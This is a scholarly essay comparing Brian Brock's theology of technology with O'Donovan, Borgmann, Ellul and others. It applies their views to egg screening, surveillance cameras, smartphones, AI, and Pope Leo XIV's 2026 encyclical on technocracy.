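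Brock imagines a machine that would find genetic defects in eggs before fertilization. Sheridan points out that this looks like a moral improvement on ordinary IVF, because clinics would destroy fewer embryos. Brock has chosen a case in which the usual Christian objection has little force. He then asks what people must already believe to find the machine useful. They must count childlessness as an illness, and they must think that preventing a woman from having a child with a genetic condition spares her a further illness. Cameron adds, in *Finding Life in a World Made Strange*, that the machine's technical standards rest on the assumption that some lives cannot be worth living.

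Clinics have had something close to this machine since about 1990. They can learn about an egg's genes by testing its polar bodies, tiny cells that the egg sheds. German clinics relied on this method for years because the country's 1990 law protected embryos but not eggs whose fertilization was still incomplete. Couples could therefore still select while Germany kept its limit. This supports Brock's suspicion that people can argue about limits without addressing the underlying wish.

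O'Donovan first asks what kind of act the clinic is performing, and whether it helps a couple to beget a child or produces one for them. Brock first asks how people came to see childlessness or disability as a problem for a machine to solve. O'Donovan would surely dislike the machine too, since it reduces chance and cures nobody. The two men would probably differ more over a woman whose fallopian tubes are blocked. O'Donovan could agree that she has a medical condition, whatever he thought of IVF as the remedy. Brock would still want to know why she and her husband felt they had to do something about it. A doctor can use O'Donovan's question more easily here, because she can find out whether the tubes are blocked.

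### Known order or particular address

The closest O'Donovan and Brock came to a direct exchange was through Donald Wood, Brock's colleague at Aberdeen. In September 2008 Wood and other theologians met in Cambridge to discuss Brock's earlier book *Singing the Ethos of God*, which is about how the Bible, and especially the Psalms, forms Christians. In a footnote to *Some Comments on Moral Realism and Scriptural Authority*, the published version of his paper, Wood asks whether Brock is careful enough in moving from describing the world to saying what people should do. Wood took the question from a 2007 article in which O'Donovan put it to Hans Ulrich, one of Brock's teachers in theology. In the main text Wood also contrasts Brock with O'Donovan, who holds that God's authority reaches people through created structures and not directly.

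In *Attunement to Saints Past and Present*, Brock replies that the footnote is a more sophisticated form of the worry that Christian ethics can't do without principles. He calls the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive language unbiblical. He argues that the Ten Commandments and Paul's letters were messages to particular people, so readers can't simply extract a timeless list of rules from them. Even with a list, they would have to know which rule applied. He mentions Rahab, who hid Israel's spies in her brothel, as someone God drew into an action that would look doubtful under modern principles. He adds that Christians who think they have the complete list no longer need the Holy Spirit to guide them.

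For O'Donovan, moral reasoning starts with describing the world. Someone commanded to love his neighbor, for example, has to know what a neighbor is before he can obey. First Things' *A word from God* quotes his remark that describing the world belongs "on the ground floor" of practical reason. O'Donovan has also written that the term "natural law" directs moral thought toward practice, while "created order" directs it toward description.

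O'Donovan could make a stronger reply: without a known order, people can't tell whether God is addressing them or they are following their own wishes. Suppose a couple sincerely believe that God wants them to use the egg-testing machine, because loving parents would spare a child from suffering. They may be right, or they may believe this because they are frightened. Brock would send them to the Bible and their congregation. But the congregation would have to give them reasons, and a good reason would apply to other couples in the same position, which makes it very close to a principle. Brock's own objection to the machine also relies on a general assumption, rather than on God having spoken to him about this device. He objects that using it means treating some lives as not worth living, which assumes something about the worth of every human life.

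Brock could answer that people read their wishes into nature just as easily. Aristotle, for example, thought some people were slaves by nature. Even O'Donovan's remark about vegetables is a little suspicious, because saying that they exist to be food sounds rather like Heidegger's standing reserve. Wood begins his paper with G. K. Chesterton's remark that nobody can properly wonder at a tree while thinking of it as made for a giraffe to eat. Claims about the created order therefore need correcting too, and Brock thinks the correction has to come from God.

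O'Donovan has moved some way toward this view. Ben Paulus, in an overview published with Chaplin's introduction to *Oliver O’Donovan’s Self, World, and Time*, explains that the 2013 book has more on prayer and on the person who has to act. O'Donovan writes there that the world doesn't interpret itself and that practical reason "looks for a word" from God. He still criticizes Karl Barth's aversion to general moral principles, and Brock names Barth as the most forceful advocate of Brock's own position.

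O'Donovan and Brock still disagree about whether people can state what they have learned from God in general terms and apply it to the next case. Brock quotes Luther's view that there can be no obedience while God is silent, and that it isn't enough for God to speak unless he "speaks to you." O'Donovan has the stronger argument, because a hospital committee has to decide about a machine whether or not any of its members has heard from God.

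Brock's complaint that people who talk of limits are asking only where to stop is also at least partly wrong about O'Donovan. When O'Donovan writes of "limits to the appropriateness of our 'making'," he means that some activities, such as having a child, aren't making at all. Marriage, Brock's favorite model of the moral life, has limits of this kind, since spouses promise to be faithful, but happy spouses don't keep asking how close they can get to breaking that promise.

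### Borgmann on the stove and the furnace

Borgmann grew up in a Catholic household in Freiburg, where Heidegger taught, and came to philosophy through Heidegger's lectures and writings. His best-known example is the wood-burning stove. Jonathan Lipps explains in the Ellul Forum (2019) that the stove gave a family more than heat. Somebody had to cut wood in the forest, and because the stove warmed only a small area, the family sat near it and shared music or stories. Central heating supplies the same warmth to every room, so each person can go off and be entertained alone.

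Borgmann calls the furnace a device because it separates the good that people want, which he calls a commodity, from the machinery that produces it. Engineers can then replace the machinery freely, provided that the warmth stays the same. They aim to make the good available, which for Borgmann means instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy. He finds this device paradigm in microwave dinners and in Cool Whip, the ready-made substitute for whipped cream. People lose the benefits of the older way that no one had thought to list, such as the evenings around the stove.

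This account fills a gap in Ellul's. Borgmann objects that efficiency is "a systematically incomplete concept," because nobody can call a method efficient without first fixing a goal. Availability supplies that goal, since people want as much of the good as they can get with as little trouble as possible. Borgmann also tries to avoid treating technology as a force with a will of its own. Lipps thinks the two were closer on this point than readers have noticed, since Ellul accepted that human beings make the decisions, and Borgmann served on the advisory council of the International Jacques Ellul Society. They differ more over what to do. Ellul compared himself to a physician who diagnoses a disease, whereas Borgmann proposed a reform that would restrict technology to a supporting role.

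Borgmann's account of the stove idealizes the past. Wood smoke is bad for the lungs, and somebody, often a woman, a child or a servant, had to carry the logs and clean out the ashes. Families sat together because the other rooms were freezing. A furnace that frees them from this is a real benefit, even if they talk less.

Borgmann wants people to choose some demanding activities they no longer need to do, and to do them regularly, though he doesn't ask anyone to give up heating their home. He calls these activities focal practices, after the Latin word *focus*, meaning hearth. Running is one of his examples, and PBS mentions family dinners and civic festivals. He warns against recommending them as efficient, because that would turn them into devices. Dinner becomes a device, for example, when a family eats together only because the parents have read that it improves children's grades.

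In *Power Failure* (2003), Borgmann applies these ideas to the church. He argues that Christians should "restrain and redeem" technology, in the words of Christianity Today's *Taming the Techno Monster* (2003), rather than demolish it or run away from it. Acton Institute's *Technology Culture and Christianity* quotes his claim that making room for Christianity is the most promising response to technology. His central practice is the shared meal. He thinks the Eucharist, in which Christians share bread and wine as Jesus did at the Last Supper, has only a precarious place in modern culture unless Christians also cook and eat together at home.

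It is unclear whether Brock cites Borgmann in his 2010 book. Brock doesn't include him among his influences in the 2014 interview, and Cameron, Leithart, Bennett and Sheridan don't mention him in their reviews. Brock and Borgmann both learned from Heidegger, which is enough to explain why each cares about what people stop noticing when a machine does the work.

### Whether old practices can help

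Brock and Borgmann both want Christians to return to worship and shared meals, but Brock is more suspicious of habit. Leithart, in his essay for the Theopolis Institute, reports that Brock thinks Christians should treat worship as a place to listen, not as a technology for forming habits. A church that picks its hymns for their effect on character is managing its members. In *Singing the Ethos of God*, as quoted in First Things' *Word made Song*, Brock denies that any "exegetical or devotional method" can overcome God's otherness. He agrees with Wannenwetsch that churches become attached to method when they lose confidence in the Spirit.

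But listening takes practice as well. Brock calls recognizing Christ's claim "a skill," and he describes reading the Bible as a craft that people learn from those already good at it. Learning a craft requires repetition, so his objection must be to treating worship as a means to a result, and Borgmann objects to treating dinner that way. But Borgmann trusts regularity to protect a practice on evenings when nobody feels like cooking, while Brock worries that people who sing a psalm every week can stop hearing it.

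In her review for The Christian Century, Bennett asks what hope there is that "even ancient habits can do the kind of work we want." Her doubt is a problem for both of them. Brock would notice that her last few words treat prayer as a tool, but his main answer, that God speaks from beyond the present age, helps only believers.

Brock has another answer that depends less on faith. In worship, people encounter the words of the psalmists, and of Augustine and Luther, who commented on the Psalms. None of them shared the modern outlook, and Brock insists that Christians should treat such writers as contemporary voices. An unbeliever could agree that reading them makes some modern assumptions look odd. This works only if readers don't read their own assumptions into the old books, and Cameron warns that most Christians already read the Bible through their affection for technology.

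Borgmann can say that nobody has to step outside the age to cook a meal. Someone still has to chop the onions, and the children still have to come to the table at the same time. He told David Wood (2003) that reason can't govern faith but can "clear a space for it." People without faith can also follow his argument and keep the practice, which makes his answer easier to try than Brock's. Companies can easily exploit it too, and they now sell meal kits to people who want to cook and watches that turn a run into a set of figures.

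Family dinners would not much help a couple decide whether to have their eggs tested. Sheridan complains that Brock never applies his conclusion about the local congregation to that case, but the connection isn't hard to make. A couple who have spent years in church beside someone with Down syndrome, as members of Brock's own church may have done with his son Adam, know things about such a life that a test result leaves out. They might still choose the test, but they would be thinking of a person they knew when they chose. A congregation can make this possible just by welcoming that person, even if it has not escaped the technological age.

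## How Brock is used in Christian writing on digital technology and AI

Since 2010 Brock has written and spoken about cameras, smartphones and AI, and this later work supplies some of the practical detail that reviewers found lacking in *Christian Ethics in a Technological Age*. His influence is easier to find among scholars who took their doctorates at Aberdeen than in recent Christian articles on AI. Several of those articles make arguments close to his, but they start from Ellul, Grant or Luther.

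### Cameras and trust

In *Seeing through the Data Shadow*, Brock (2018) builds an account of surveillance on a complaint by the American theologian Amy Laura Hall. In 2014 Hall wrote in her local newspaper that a new traffic camera showed an "absence of neighborliness." She would rather have a nosy neighbor tell her off for running a red light. Brock writes mostly about cameras, but he uses them to represent every sensor that turns events into data, so his argument also covers card payments, phone calls and social media posts.

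Brock argues that people put up cameras where they would otherwise have to risk trusting one another, and that the cameras rarely create trust. Hall gives the example of a hospital manager, who can try to reduce mistakes by filming the operating room or by getting orderlies, nurses and doctors to talk to one another. Either may work, but only the second gives the staff practice in relying on each other. Women in hospitals, schools and shops complained that video monitoring made it harder to care for people, because someone they could not see or question was watching them. A technology assessment that counted only mistakes would leave out these effects on trust and care.

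Brock uses Swedish theologian Ola Sigurdson's history of seeing to explain why people believe what cameras show. Renaissance painters learned to arrange a scene for an ideal spectator who stood outside it. Descartes then located real sight in the mind and treated the eye as a channel, and after 1839 photography produced convincing pictures without any human eye. At each stage, seeing depended less on a relationship between two people. Brock adds Ellul's point, from *The Humiliation of the Word*, that people feel certain of what they have seen and struggle to get enough distance to criticize it. Here he openly borrows from Ellul on technology, which he didn't do in the 2014 interview.

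Digital pictures weaken this certainty because anyone with a computer can alter them. Viewers have to ask who is showing them a picture and whether they trust that person. Brock concludes that data are only a shadow of reality, since somebody always decides where to point the sensor and what it should pick up. He also suggests that CCTV will lose its authority as people learn how easily others can tamper with it, but the early sign he offers, the television drama *Mr. Robot*, about a hacker, is weak evidence. A shopkeeper who checks her recordings to see who took a bicycle has to trust only her own camera, even if she doubts pictures online.

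Brock's remedy for surveillance is direct conversation with the people who do the watching. He expects that the law will have to force open the companies and agencies that hold the data, but he thinks legal change won't last without these conversations. He bases this on the incarnation. Jesus saw people from a particular place, with human eyes, and his attention brought lepers and foreigners out of hiding, whereas the guard in the Panopticon hides himself in order to watch.

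A congregation could try this in its own town by inviting the official who runs the traffic cameras to supper. It is much harder with Facebook, which Brock also has in mind, because a user can't find out who is watching her, and often no employee looks at her data. The argument also doesn't account for cameras used by the weaker party. Hall says that clear footage did not mend New York after police killed Eric Garner in 2014. But a friend of Garner's filmed the killing on his phone, and without that recording the public would have depended heavily on the officers' account.

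### "To what end?"

Brock discusses AI in an undated interview with AI and Faith that seems to date from about 2022, since he mentions Covid checks at airports. He calls the claim that AI is coming and everyone must get ready "as speculative as the claim that the Kingdom of Heaven is coming," and he wants to bring out the beliefs about a good life behind such forecasts. He first noticed beliefs of this kind in the mid-1990s at Loma Linda, where one team hoped to transplant baboon hearts into human infants and another kept alive babies born without most of their brains for their organs. Both teams defended their work with a theology he didn't recognize.

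The forecast about AI has come true. OpenAI said on September 29, 2026, in "DevDay 2026 Recap," that it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Brock's comparison was unfair even when he made it, because forecasters could point to improving systems and growing investment, and nobody has comparable evidence for the date of the Kingdom. His criticism of the second half of the sentence was stronger, because "We need to get ready" presents the decisions of companies and investors as something other people can only prepare for.

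The question he puts in its place, "To what end?", still applies to AI. The number of users shows that people find chatbots useful for many small purposes, such as drafting a letter, but it doesn't show what the companies are trying to bring about or whether those users would want it. Brock also advises people to ask what they are already sacrificing, which is easier now that they have AI to examine. He learned to ask this as a boy in Houston, where he lived across the fence from a huge oil refinery.

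Brock thinks commercial power is driving the development of AI. He follows Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which describes companies that turn records of people's behavior into predictions and sell them. He compares Mark Zuckerberg to John D. Rockefeller, with information as the new oil, and fears that businesses will use hidden incentives to steer people whom governments would have had to persuade openly. He also says employers like Amazon make it "almost inevitable" that warehouse workers will have to accept brain implants. Brock objects when technologists call AI inevitable, and his own claim is open to the same objection, since workers can organize and legislatures can ban the practice.

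Brock also accuses Silicon Valley of helping disabled people only to win support for technologies such as implants. He can't know that this is the only motive, and a paralyzed person who can move a cursor again benefits whatever the company's motives. He argues more convincingly that the strategy would work because the public assumes disability is so terrible that disabled people won't object to a hole in the head. He found a similar assumption, that some lives are hardly worth living, behind the egg-testing machine.

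Brock refuses to carry a smartphone, and his most practical proposal is that members of a congregation go away together for a week without their phones, then spend a week of ordinary life without them and see what goes wrong. He calls this "a diagnostic act." Brock himself found it very hard to fly through Amsterdam or Paris without a smartphone. His son Adam, who was eighteen at the time and has Down syndrome and autism, can't manage passcodes or online school, and his difficulties don't end after two weeks.

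This largely answers Dyer's complaint that Brock gives readers nothing concrete to do. It is also a procedure that anyone can follow, with or without faith, although Brock is suspicious of method. A congregation could do the same with chatbots, but it would learn less about AI that people never chose to use, such as a program that sorts job applications, because applicants cannot put that aside for a week.

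Brock doesn't object to every change to the body. He says he is already a cyborg, since he takes antibiotics and uses a spell-checker. He distinguishes between people who change themselves to give life to others and people who do it to escape death.

### Creatures and screens

In *Joining Creation's Praise*, Brock (2025) places these remarks within a general Christian ethics of about 1,200 pages. He began the 2010 book with three philosophers, but in this one he follows the first chapters of Genesis and asks what it means for human beings to be creatures among other creatures. His subjects include food, work, marriage and politics. The book's abstract doesn't mention AI, but it includes the question of how people should approach manipulating other creatures and "joining ourselves to them."

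Brock still differs from O'Donovan in his book on creation. The abstract emphasizes the Creator's present work more than anything God did in the past, so Brock continues to treat creation as a place where God addresses people. O'Donovan puts more weight on an order that people can describe. Brock also wants an "invitational rather than argumentative tone," because he thinks he would falsify his message if he tried to force readers out of their wrong ideas. This tone suits an ethic of listening, but it may make the book hard to use in a debate about AI, where writers tend to look for a claim they can defend or attack.

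In May 2026 Brock discussed the book with Cole Feix in a conversation published as So We Speak's *Smart Phones, AI, and Rejecting Our Creatureliness* (2026). The accompanying description includes the question of whether many technological trends, including AI, are attempts to escape the risk, dependence and bodily life of being a creature. Brock argues from Genesis that God made human beings for relationships, material life and Sabbath rest. The idea of escape fits the hope of uploading a mind to a computer, which he had already described to AI and Faith as a refusal to face death, but it fits ordinary uses of AI less well. A nurse who asks a chatbot to check a dose may be acknowledging that, as a creature, she has a limited memory.

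### Ellul's readers at Aberdeen

Two studies of Ellul show Brock's influence as a teacher and colleague. Jacob Marques Rollison (2020), whose essay on technological morality appeared earlier in this report, has a doctorate in theological ethics from Aberdeen. In *A New Reading of Jacques Ellul*, he interprets Ellul's work through the idea of presence, meaning how Christians are present to the people around them and speak to them. He argues that a personal crisis changed Ellul's theology, and that the crisis shows in Ellul's engagement with Foucault. Ellul and Brock both read Barth and Foucault, but Ellul found in Foucault a challenge to presence, while Brock found him helpful for describing daily discipline.

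Brock endorsed Rollison's book, praising "an excitingly new Ellul for an information age." The endorsement doesn't show that Rollison took his argument from Brock.

Brock has a closer link to Michael Morelli, who teaches theology and culture in Canada. In Personalist Manifesto(s)'s *Joining Creation's Praise*, the writer says that Brock supervised his doctoral thesis on Ellul and Paul Virilio, a French theorist of speed, and endorsed the resulting book. The description fits Morelli's *Theology, ethics, and technology in the work of Jacques Ellul* (2021), which argues that the two Frenchmen exposed technology as the main idol of modern life. The writer adds that Brock has spent a fair amount of time reading, writing and talking about Ellul. This former student's account suggests that Brock's interest in Ellul went well beyond the few references in his earlier work.

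Morelli reports that Ellul traced technology back to Cain, who used a city and clothing to protect himself after walking away from God. Brock makes much the same point about the fig leaves and credits it to Ellul. Virilio's answer to the speed of modern life was Sabbath rest, which Brock also recommends in the 2026 conversation, though he could have taken the idea directly from Genesis. Jack Esselink admired Morelli's book in his review for the Ellul Forum (2022) but found little evidence that Ellul and Virilio had much to do with each other. It is similarly difficult to establish how much the older critics influenced Brock.

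In *The Undivided Body*, a separate essay on churches and surveillance, Morelli names Zuboff and the theologians Rachel Muers and Eric Stoddart as his main dialogue partners. He shares Brock's concern that surveillance divides people, but where Brock wants Christians to approach the people doing the watching, Morelli wants churches and homes to become refuges with as little surveillance as possible. A church can act on Morelli's advice immediately, for example by unplugging a smart speaker, but Brock's advice is more likely to help the neighbors, who will still live under cameras outside the building.

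### Articles on AI

Jason Thacker, who wrote *The Age of AI* (2020), is one writer on AI who does discuss Brock. In the article on Christian responsibility cited earlier, he presents Brock's view of ethics as a faith that sees creation truly, an idea from the constructive half of Brock's 2010 book. In her 2011 review, Bennett applies Brock's diagnosis to digital media, though she is less sure of his remedy. She describes how pastors eagerly adopt a new tool to stay relevant after it takes off in the secular world.

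Some more recent articles on the same subjects don't cite Brock. They are too few to show that nobody else cites him, but they suggest that writers can reach similar conclusions without citing him.

Xu (2025), in *The Digitalized Image of God and Corrupted Human Nature*, cites neither Brock nor any of the four older critics. He argues that AI is never neutral because it copies the values, good and bad, of the people who design and use it. One of his examples is ElliQ, a talking robot for older people. Its makers report that 95% of users find it useful against loneliness, but Xu worries that it lets relatives avoid their duty to care. Brock would probably first ask how people came to see loneliness as a problem for a machine to solve.

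*AI, Agency, and the Human Will*, a Lutheran article from 2025, distinguishes harms, which are bad consequences, from wrongs, which can occur even when nobody suffers. Its example is a pastor who has an AI system write a sermon and then preaches whatever it produces. The congregation may enjoy the sermon, but the pastor has let the system decide what is worth saying and has become its tool. Brock makes a similar objection to technology assessment, which weighs consequences by a standard it never examines. However, the article relies on Luther and recent philosophy and doesn't discuss Brock. It recommends prayer, as well as mockery of the idea that AI can choose for us.

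The example works only if the pastor completely hands over the judgment about what the congregation needs to hear. A pastor who throws out half the draft and challenges the rest is still making that judgment.

Other writers draw directly on the older critics. Theopolis Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in the City of God* uses Ellul's idea of technique to explain the fear that algorithms are coming to rule human life by turning it into measurable signals. In *Technology and the Human Person in the Age of AI*, McPherson draws on Grant and the French philosopher Simone Weil, and warns that people who call AI's progress necessary easily come to call it good. Brock makes a very similar complaint about the claim that "AI is coming", and the fact that he had also studied Grant is enough to explain the similarity.

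O'Donovan and Borgmann seem to be neglected in this literature. O'Donovan's contrast between begetting and making bears directly on whether a machine could be our equal, and Borgmann's device paradigm applies to a robot that provides company without being a companion. Xu discusses both subjects but draws on neither of them.

### The Pope on technocracy

Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical (a formal teaching letter), *Magnifica humanitas*, on May 25, 2026. In *Technology and Theology, as Artificial Intelligence Comes of Age*, Amo Usanos and Farrugia (2026) write that the encyclical's ethical evaluation of AI centers on technocracy. In an interview with *Comment*, the American ethicist Brian Patrick Green explains the Catholic term "technocratic paradigm" as a worldview that reduces people and the rest of creation to raw material, data and units of production.

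This is almost the same as Heidegger's idea of standing reserve, and Brock could accept it unchanged. But the Catholic critique has its own history. Pope Francis made the phrase well known in *Laudato si'* (2015), where he drew on Romano Guardini, a Catholic theologian who was writing about technology in the 1920s. Amo Usanos and Farrugia list three works by Ellul but none by Brock, Grant, O'Donovan or Borgmann. They also discuss Barth's view that technology is one of the "masterless powers" that people create and then can't control, but they don't draw on Brock for it.

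Leo is more willing than Brock to praise human making, and writes that innovation can be "a human form of participation in the divine act of creation." Brock distrusts this argument, which Demetrius, the silversmith who made shrines of Artemis, could also have used. But Leo also writes that every design choice "reflects a vision of humanity," which is close to Brock's view that people judge what is worth doing before they build anything. Amo Usanos and Farrugia blur this point when they endorse the novelist Javier Cercas's remark that the problem is only how we use technology. Grant wrote his essay on the computer to refute that idea.

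Leo also teaches that human dignity doesn't depend on a person's abilities. Brock needs the same premise when he objects to companies using disabled people to promote implants. Leo states it as a general principle, so a regulator could apply it to future devices.
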